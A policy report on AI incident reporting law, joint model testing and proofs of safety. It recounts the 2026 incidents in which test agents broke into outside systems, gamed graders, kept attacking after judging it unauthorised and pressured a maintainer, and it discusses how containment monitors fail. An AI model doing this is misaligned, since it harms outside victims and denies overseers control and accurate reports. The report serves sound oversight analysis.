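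Widely shared tests also lose their value as models learn the answers. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the US institute, argues that governments need tests that models have never seen. His company has a commercial interest in this view, but the network also warns in its guide that models may have trained on public questions. The institutes thought two of the three tests in their first exercise were probably already too easy to distinguish between good models.

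A less obvious risk is that a mistake in a shared test affects everyone who uses it. If ten governments had relied on the puzzle with the wrong file name, all ten would have underestimated the agents, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the result.

NIST has started a programme in which developers submit models and NIST tests them on secret data, using common scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety rather than dangerous abilities. An international version could give every institute the same specification and grading rules but let each write its own hidden questions. The institutes would also need to run a small shared set of questions to check that their tests were equally hard.

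### What a testing clause would have to fix

If a treaty clause required only "joint testing", whoever ran the test would make all these choices. The exercises suggest that negotiators would have to settle six matters.

The clause should define which models it covers with a threshold that developers can apply themselves, and it should include models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells. For agents, it should name the whole system to be tested, including its tools and permissions.

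The first exercise took parts of two months, even though it used three existing tests and a public model. A 30-day testing period would therefore be realistic only if the institutes had prepared their questions, translations and graders beforehand. The period should start when examiners have working access, not when the company announces its plans. It should end before the developer releases the model or gives it access to outside systems, whichever comes first.

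At least two institutes should be able to run the model themselves, so that one can catch the other's errors. They need full logs, enough computing time for repeated attempts, and versions of the model with and without safeguards. If they test only the version with safeguards, they could miss an ability that the model refuses to use but that an attacker might later unlock.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes named cyberattacks, chemical and biological capabilities, and software research and development as areas where reliable tests matter most. The exercises that tested AI agents also covered data leaks and fraud. The agreement should list the areas it covers. Even if a technical body writes the tasks, the agreement should set how that body chooses a scoring rule, because otherwise a government could make a model look safer by giving it fewer attempts at each task.

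Reports on joint tests should give, for each result, the model version, settings, number of attempts, grading method, margin of error and any sign that the model recognised the test. The testing institutes could share complete logs with each other and send other governments a version without dangerous details, as British banks do when they report to their supervisor. Participants should also have a written right to publish a dissenting assessment.

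Another test should follow a new version of the model, new tools, wider permissions, a serious incident or the discovery of a fault in the original test. Two institutes whose results differ by more than an agreed margin should have to exchange code and transcripts and rerun the test, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did voluntarily in 2024.

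## The first deadlines for reporting AI incidents, 2025 and 2026

An institute can retest a model after a serious incident only if someone tells it about the incident. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 set no deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union set deadlines in July 2025 in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California followed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's older rules on AI-generated content also require reports but do not specify a number of days.

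### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice, sets four deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to comply with the Act.

California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four but allows less time to report them. According to the Future of Life Institute, two sets of Chinese rules require companies to remove and report unlawful AI-generated content.

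| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Chinese content rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of generative AI and synthetic media services |
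| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities |
| Trigger | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Theft of or tampering with weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same four | Unlawful content and misuse by users |
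| First deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days | 72 hours | "Timely" or similar wording |
| Contents | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, advice to authorities | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | As in California | The incident and any misuse by users |

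Both state laws also require a warning within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A hundred separate cyberattacks that each caused $20 million in damage would not meet the damage threshold, even though the total would be $2 billion.

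The EU code requires much more follow-up. A company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include the root cause, the model outputs that contributed, any safeguards that failed and any related near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years. It must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users how to report problems.

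California lets a company amend its report but does not require it to. The law also does not require the report to name the model, although the state could ask for the name on its form.

### A stolen model, day by day

Suppose that a developer has signed the EU code and operates in both states. On 1 March 2027 it discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt. On 1 April it learns that someone in Toronto used the stolen copy to make a poison that killed one person.

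| Recipient | After the theft | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | First report by 6 March | Report of the death by 11 April |
| New York | No duty | Report by 4 April |
| California | No duty | Report by 16 April |
| Chinese authorities, if the developer offers a service there | No duty under the AI content rules | No duty under those rules unless the service produced unlawful content |
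| Canadian authorities | No AI reporting duty | No AI reporting duty |

If the poisoner might attack again, the state laws would also require the 24-hour warning by 2 April. China's general cybersecurity rules, which give most network operators only four hours to report a serious incident, might also apply to the theft.

Throughout March, the AI Office might be the only authority that knew about the theft. The 24-hour rule would not change this, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and a theft that has injured nobody does not.

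New York nearly had a stricter rule. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version of the state's law could require unauthorised access to a model's weights to be reported within 72 hours, even without any injury, if the access suggested that the model could cause critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment in March 2026 brought some key definitions into line with California's. The shorter, 72-hour deadline remained, but fewer incidents would trigger it.

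California and New York would not require a report if a spy stole the weights and nobody was hurt, but they could require one if the model had copied itself out. The developer would have to report the escape, even if it hurt nobody, if the model had deceived the developer to get round its controls and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it would not count. The deadline would be 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days in either case.

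Canada might not learn of an incident from any of these authorities. California's law lets officials pass reports to the federal government and to state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The reporting rules in the EU code do not require the AI Office to warn countries outside the EU.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

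Canada's position is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 27 provisions that required or recommended some form of reporting across the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Japan, India, Brazil and the UK. Ten of the twenty had no such provisions of their own, although EU law covers two of these, France and Germany.

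The researchers argue that an enforceable duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only six of the 27 provisions set a fixed deadline, and 19 set no consequence. Three set both a deadline and a consequence: two in EU law and one for Brazilian courts that use generative AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding rule in force requiring the company behind a model to report serious incidents.

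Some governments take AI incident reports through channels they built for other purposes. India requires reports of some AI incidents to its cybersecurity response team within six hours. South Korea has a general AI law, but its guidance asks financial companies to use the existing channel for financial incidents. This approach is quick to set up, since companies already know the regulator. But the channels keep their original reporting criteria, which can miss some AI incidents. If a medical chatbot gives thousands of patients dangerous advice, there may be no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment to report.

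An authority can adapt what triggers a report. For example, Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so that it can separate those reports from others.

Schwab and colleagues also found no body responsible for combining reports across companies and models. If the same failure appeared in three developers' models, each developer might report its own case without any authority noticing the pattern.

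### One form for different laws

A common form would make patterns across incidents easier to find. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 fields, only some of them mandatory. The fields include what happened and when, the type and severity of harm, who suffered it, the industry, and the AI system involved.

Each country can keep its own laws and decide which incidents companies must report. When a report arrives, the authority enters the facts using fields and categories shared with other countries. An official elsewhere can then search for a model or a type of harm without knowing which law the company reported under.

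In the example of the stolen model, the AI Office might record a cybersecurity breach, while Canadian police might record a poisoning. The two records would look unrelated if each authority used its own categories, but an analyst could connect them if both named the model and its developer. A record based only on the four items that California requires might not include that information.

The framework gives governments a standard format that lets them read each other's incident records, but it does not require them to share those records. They would still need to agree on which records to exchange, how quickly, and who may see the confidential parts. They could negotiate this without first agreeing on one legal definition of a serious incident.

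### Sharing, reporting and responding

At a workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguished three activities that discussions of incidents often mix together. NIST published the slides as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to help them learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is formal notification, usually by a company to an authority, within a set time after an incident. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and it starts as soon as someone identifies the incident.

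After the theft in the example, the developer would shut the intruders out and find out what else they had taken. It would report the theft to the AI Office by the fifth day. It could also describe the intruders' methods to other developers, who might be the next targets.

The three need different rules. In its slides, the forum warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If telling a competitor about a weakness could start a legal deadline, a company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing, much as lawyers already discourage written reports on cyberattacks. The forum also warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. An authority that receives reports needs someone available at any hour who can understand them and knows whom to call.

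The forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a way round a model's safeguards or a method of corrupting its training data
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks

The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how members use the agreement unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a warning reaches competitors.

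### What companies had in place

In its late-2025 survey, the institute also looked for companies' procedures for reporting serious incidents. It found no public information on such procedures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though these companies may have had unpublished ones.

Some companies had made narrower promises to governments. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the second level of its safety policy. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability and posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Both promises depend on what a model can do, so they would not necessarily require the companies to report an accident involving a less capable model.

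Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also published accounts of criminals and state-linked groups misusing their models. The accounts are useful to investigators, but the companies choose which cases to publish and when.

Companies gave more evidence that they had prepared to respond to incidents. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model update worldwide. It had used that ability when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most specific answers. It said it could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and had a named incident commander and a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies.

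These are the companies' own survey answers, and Z.ai had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. But its answers show that a developer can set up the round-the-clock contacts with authorities that a short deadline would require. California's law now requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

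### Whether near misses should count

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026) notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

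The attack increased pressure to widen the definition. In September, California's governor asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wanted the law changed, to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring would help a company notice such an event, but the state would learn of it only if the law also required a report.

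A high threshold has advantages. Death and injury are easier to recognise than "loss of control", and a small agency can examine a few serious cases properly. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the concern that reporting could become a formality, citing the requirement for large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, even when nothing has changed. The American cybersecurity rule that would have covered 316,000 organisations drew similar complaints.

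An authority that hears only about deaths and disasters cannot learn from the failures that come before them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The risk of too many reports is mainly a reason to define near misses precisely. A rule covering "any worrying behaviour" would produce too many, but a rule could instead list a few events that companies must report even if nobody is hurt. The list might include the theft of frontier model weights, an agent entering an outside system without permission, and a model disabling its own monitoring. Engineers can recognise these events without estimating whether 50 people might have died.

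The EU code leaves more to the company's judgement. A company can include near misses in a report on a related serious incident. Otherwise, Schwab and colleagues explain, the AI Office will most likely learn of a near miss only if the company decides that it seriously undermines the safety case for its model and updates its documents.

Under South Korea's guidance, financial companies should report as soon as there is a concern that an AI incident could threaten the financial system. This comes closer to requiring reports of near misses, but the guidance is voluntary. None of the twenty jurisdictions had a binding duty to report AI near misses.

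### How quickly to report

Developers worry that a short deadline forces them to guess. In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum advises governments to avoid deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. An early report could attribute an incident to the wrong model, or an intrusion to an AI agent when a person was responsible.

A short deadline works best when the law also requires a follow-up. The EU code asks for the known facts first and the root cause later, and companies state in the report what information is missing. California gives companies 15 days to send what may be their only report. New York sets a 72-hour deadline but makes amendments optional, so its office could receive a hurried first account and never get a better one.

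When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company that is slow to decide what happened might argue that it has not discovered one yet. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the deadline also runs from when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The EU deadlines start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident.

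The right deadline also depends on what the recipient can do. Fifteen days may be soon enough for a regulator that wants to learn from a failure, but it is too late for a government that could help contain an agent still attacking other computers, since the attack might last only a few days. An agreement could require a short warning within 24 hours if an incident is continuing or could spread, and allow several days for other reports. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules already use a 24-hour warning.

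### Public or confidential reports

California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests. Companies may be more open with an authority if competitors and journalists cannot read their reports, and a detailed public account of how an agent escaped could help someone arrange another escape. Agencies in both states will publish yearly summaries without company names, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

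These summaries may reveal little. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expected its duties for the most powerful models to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In such a small group, useful details might identify the company, and removing them to protect it might leave only a statement that a model had behaved unexpectedly.

Without official reports, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents after telling investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claim. If it is correct, the public reports left out about two-thirds of the incidents.

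A workable compromise would be to keep the first report confidential and publish an account once the danger has passed. The authority could remove instructions that would help an attacker but still describe the cause, the harm and the safeguards that failed. Air accident investigators publish reports of this kind, and airlines that had no part in the accident can learn from them. Any government whose territory or citizens were affected would need the details sooner.

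### Protection for those who report

A company might not report an incident if the report could be used as evidence against it. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The state laws keep reports out of public records, but unlike the American cyber reporting law CIRCIA, their reporting sections do not bar courts from using reports as evidence.

India has considered a more lenient approach. Its national guidelines propose an AI incident database to which organisations could report without fear of penalty, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to disclosure. This could encourage companies to report embarrassing mistakes, but a company that stayed silent would lose little. California and New York can fine large developers for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but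 do not face that fine.

A law can both punish a company for hiding an incident and promise not to treat a prompt report as an admission of fault. The company would still be liable for the harm itself, as it is under NIS2.

Employees also need protection, because they may be the only people outside management who know that a company has missed a deadline. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous reporting channel, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The penalty for breaching California's whistleblower protections is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But employees can also sue the company, according to National Law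 Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act. An engineer there can still report an incident as a member of the public, but would have to rely on general employment law for protection. The state office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

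## The AI agent incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test entered the computer systems of companies and a government agency that had no part in the tests. In each case, the agents got past the limits that their testers had set or assumed. Nobody died, and the confirmed damage was limited, but governments now had real cases in which to ask who should have told whom, and how soon.

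### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards turned off to reveal the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks looked for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

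Between 11 and 13 July, the AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They also used a few customer accounts on other services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. By 16 July it had reported the attack to law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to AI agents running on an unknown model. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after an internal alert, OpenAI's staff realised that their own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

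OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Another alert on 5 July led investigators to a serious breach of one of OpenAI's own systems. The company made repairs and resumed its cyberattack tests two days later.

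### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after being denied some information there. The agent read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

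OpenAI found the break-in on 11 August while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 30 days after discovering the break-in and 84 days after it happened. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

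The notice was an email to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

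Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

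### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyberattack tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, according to Fortune (2026).

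Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data and kept attacking after it had evidence that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic suspended its cyberattack tests on 23 July and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July. Two had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Anthropic published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

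### A government's own test

That July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

The institute reported that no harm resulted from the incident. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which its researchers had replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

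### Which rules applied

None of the reporting rules then in force clearly required a developer to tell a government about these incidents. California interpreted its law, SB 53, as setting a threshold that the Hugging Face attack did not meet, and the other cases did not involve death, injury or mass damage either. New York's law and CIRCIA, the American cyber reporting law, were not yet in force. CIRCIA would require the organisation attacked to report.

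The EU's code of practice came closest to covering these incidents, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Act, on which the code is based, applies to models that companies put on the EU market. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack than the research model did. OpenAI could argue that neither the research model nor a test version of GPT-5.6 with its safeguards off was on the market. The Medicare agent was also internal. A report to the EU would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

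Australia was still considering a mandatory reporting rule in October. The British incident exposed another gap, since rules for developers do not bind a government institute that runs a test. A contractor's mistake caused the Anthropic cases, so a duty to report would also need to cover whoever runs the test, not only the company that trained the model.

Existing definitions of an incident are broad enough to include accidents during tests, but the laws had narrower reporting triggers. The OECD runs an online monitor of AI incidents, whose entries are written by AI and do not represent the OECD's official views. Two entries, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attribute the breaches directly to AI systems malfunctioning in tests.

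In another incident, OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The lack of a standard may explain why companies disclose different things, but a company can tell a victim about a break-in without one.

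### What a 72-hour duty would have changed

Suppose developers had 72 hours to report any case in which their agent entered an outside system without permission, including during internal tests. They would have to tell the system's owner and the governments of both countries. The 72 hours would start when the developer had good reason to believe its agent was responsible.

| | Break-in | Developer knew | Victim told | Notice due under the 72-hour duty |
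|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 23 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 14 August |
| Anthropic's three cases | April to July | Between 21 and 27 July | From 27 July | Between 24 and 30 July |

Australia would have heard 27 days sooner. The other victims would have gained little or nothing, although the developer would have formally notified governments within days.

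The reporting duty would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, or the roughly three months before Anthropic found its earliest case. On its own, it would give companies a reason not to look, since a developer that doesn't search its logs never has to report. It would need to come with a duty to monitor tests, which OpenAI itself has asked California to require.

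A 72-hour deadline is also too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even a report sent 72 hours after the first action would have arrived after the attack ended.

A wider reporting trigger might have helped more. If developers also had to report agents that escaped a test environment or broke into the developer's own systems, the alert of 27 June could have led to a report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But OpenAI's responders had investigated that alert and let the test continue, and a regulator relying on their summary might have agreed with that decision. The report would have been more useful on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced an attack by unidentified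 AI agents. An authority that already knew about the incident at OpenAI could have asked OpenAI to check whether its agents were responsible.

Even a prompt notice can go astray, as the Medicare email did, if nobody at the receiving end is on call to read it.

OpenAI had delayed its notice to Australia because it wanted more facts. Kwon apologised at the October hearing and said the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

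### Loss of control or bad engineering

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI suggested that the incidents could be early signs of loss of control. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers them engineering mistakes.

The incidents involved many ordinary mistakes. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI gave its agents tasks that may have been impossible to complete legitimately, and its staff let tests continue after alerts. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the cheating that its agents later took further. Both companies maintain that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked the behaviour.

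These mistakes explain how the agents reached real systems, but not everything they did there. Two of Anthropic's models found evidence that their targets were real, and one stopped while the other kept going. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately began dividing up the work. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but the attack went ahead. Most had already found the answers they needed by cheating but wrongly believed that the grading system required more, and the attack did not improve their scores.

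OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company has a commercial interest in people thinking its models are powerful, but one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The people in charge lost track of what their agents were doing, but the evidence does not show that they were unable to stop them. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut down the research model within days. METR has catalogued 44 other incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, no agent in those incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. Losing track of an agent is a milder failure than losing the power to stop it, but it is still serious because people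 will not step in if they have not noticed what the agent is doing.

This dispute affects what an incident report should contain, though negotiators can write a reporting rule without settling it. Investigators can find evidence of an engineering mistake in network settings, permissions and ignored alerts. To find out why one model stopped and another did not, they also need the agents' written reasoning and training history.

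### What the cases show about frequency

Anthropic published the best figures. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could potentially have reached the internet, and found the three incidents in six of them. That is one affected organisation for every 47,000 runs. Three cases are too few for a precise rate. If they were independent random events, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one in 16,000 to one in 228,000. The rate also applies only to tests in which someone had told the model to attack a computer, which most users never do.

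OpenAI has searched billions of runs and told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. That is very roughly one organisation for every ten million runs, a rate over 200 times lower than Anthropic's. The difference does not show that OpenAI's agents are safer, because OpenAI's total includes many kinds of training runs, while Anthropic counted only cyberattack tests that might have reached the internet. In October, OpenAI was also still searching records going back to November 2025.

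The number of disclosed cases depends heavily on who searches for them. Hugging Face's discovery led OpenAI to search its records, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own. The run of disclosures that summer may therefore reflect more searching as well as more misbehaviour. Victims' reports would also miss some cases, since Services Australia and two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing.

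METR's catalogue has a similar bias. It took 24 of its 44 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's and three from OpenAI's. This gap may reflect how much detail each company published rather than how often its agents misbehaved. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

The disclosed cases show that agents from at least two developers have broken into real systems during tests, and that the victims can fail to notice. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary use or whether it is becoming more common. Aviation and healthcare can study such questions because they collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. For AI agents, a reporting rule could require each developer to state how many runs it searched, how many of those could have reached the internet,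 and how it looked for intrusions.

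## From company reports to outside examiners

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. An agreement could require stronger proof of safety than a developer's own account. This table lists forms of proof roughly from weakest to strongest. They differ mainly in how much an outsider can check without relying on the developer.

| Form of proof | What the outsider sees | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
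|---|---|---|---|
| Model report | Results and descriptions that the developer selects | What the developer claims, on the record | The developer can leave out bad results, or the conditions behind a good one |
| Safety case | A claim, with the argument and evidence for it | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | A neat argument can rest on a false assumption |
| Outside evaluation | The model itself, usually for a short time | Whether the model does particular things when tested | Evaluators may fail to draw out an ability, or never see the riskiest model |
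| Audit | Internal records, systems and staff | Whether the company does what it says it does | The findings cover an agreed scope and go out of date |
| Examiners inside the firm | Daily work, internal tools and conversations | Problems that nobody outside knew to ask about | The company may control whom they meet and what they publish |

### What a company writes about itself

A model report describes what a model can do, which dangers the developer tested for and which safeguards it added. A reader who sees only a score cannot tell how many attempts the model had or how the testers graded its answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to fix this, starting with chemical and biological tests. Developers would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. An expert could then judge the tests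 in the report, but would still not know about any test the developer ran but left out.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The full report includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The public gets a summary at most, and governments outside the EU have no right under the code to see the rest.

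Company reports sometimes contain unflattering facts. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers learned of the gap only because Anthropic eventually found it.

### A short safety case

Suppose that a developer wants to run cyberattack tests on a new agent and has to show a regulator that the agent will stay inside the test environment. This invented safety case has four parts:

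- **Claim:** Fewer than one test run in 50,000 will reach an outside computer before something stops it.
- **Argument:** To get out, an agent has to pass a barrier that blocks the internet and then a monitor that halts the run if the barrier fails.
- **Evidence:** In earlier tests, the barrier failed in one run in 1,000. When engineers staged 200 escapes, the monitor missed three, or 1.5 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives about one escape in 67,000 runs.
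- **Assumption most likely to fail:** The barrier and the monitor fail independently.

If one wrong network setting both opens the barrier and disconnects the monitor, the monitor will miss every escape. The rate of undetected escapes is then one in 1,000, fifty times the limit. This danger is realistic, since a misconfigured test environment led to Anthropic's three incidents. The monitor's three misses in 200 attempts are also weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true miss rate above 4 percent, which would break the limit even if the safeguards were independent.

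The safety case gives a regulator more to question than the statement "we have two layers of protection" would. It shows that the developer should test the barrier and monitor together, with realistic faults, and stage many more escapes. But the developer also chose the claim that the safety case defends, which is that the agent will not leave its test environment. An agent that stays inside could still deceive the people running it.

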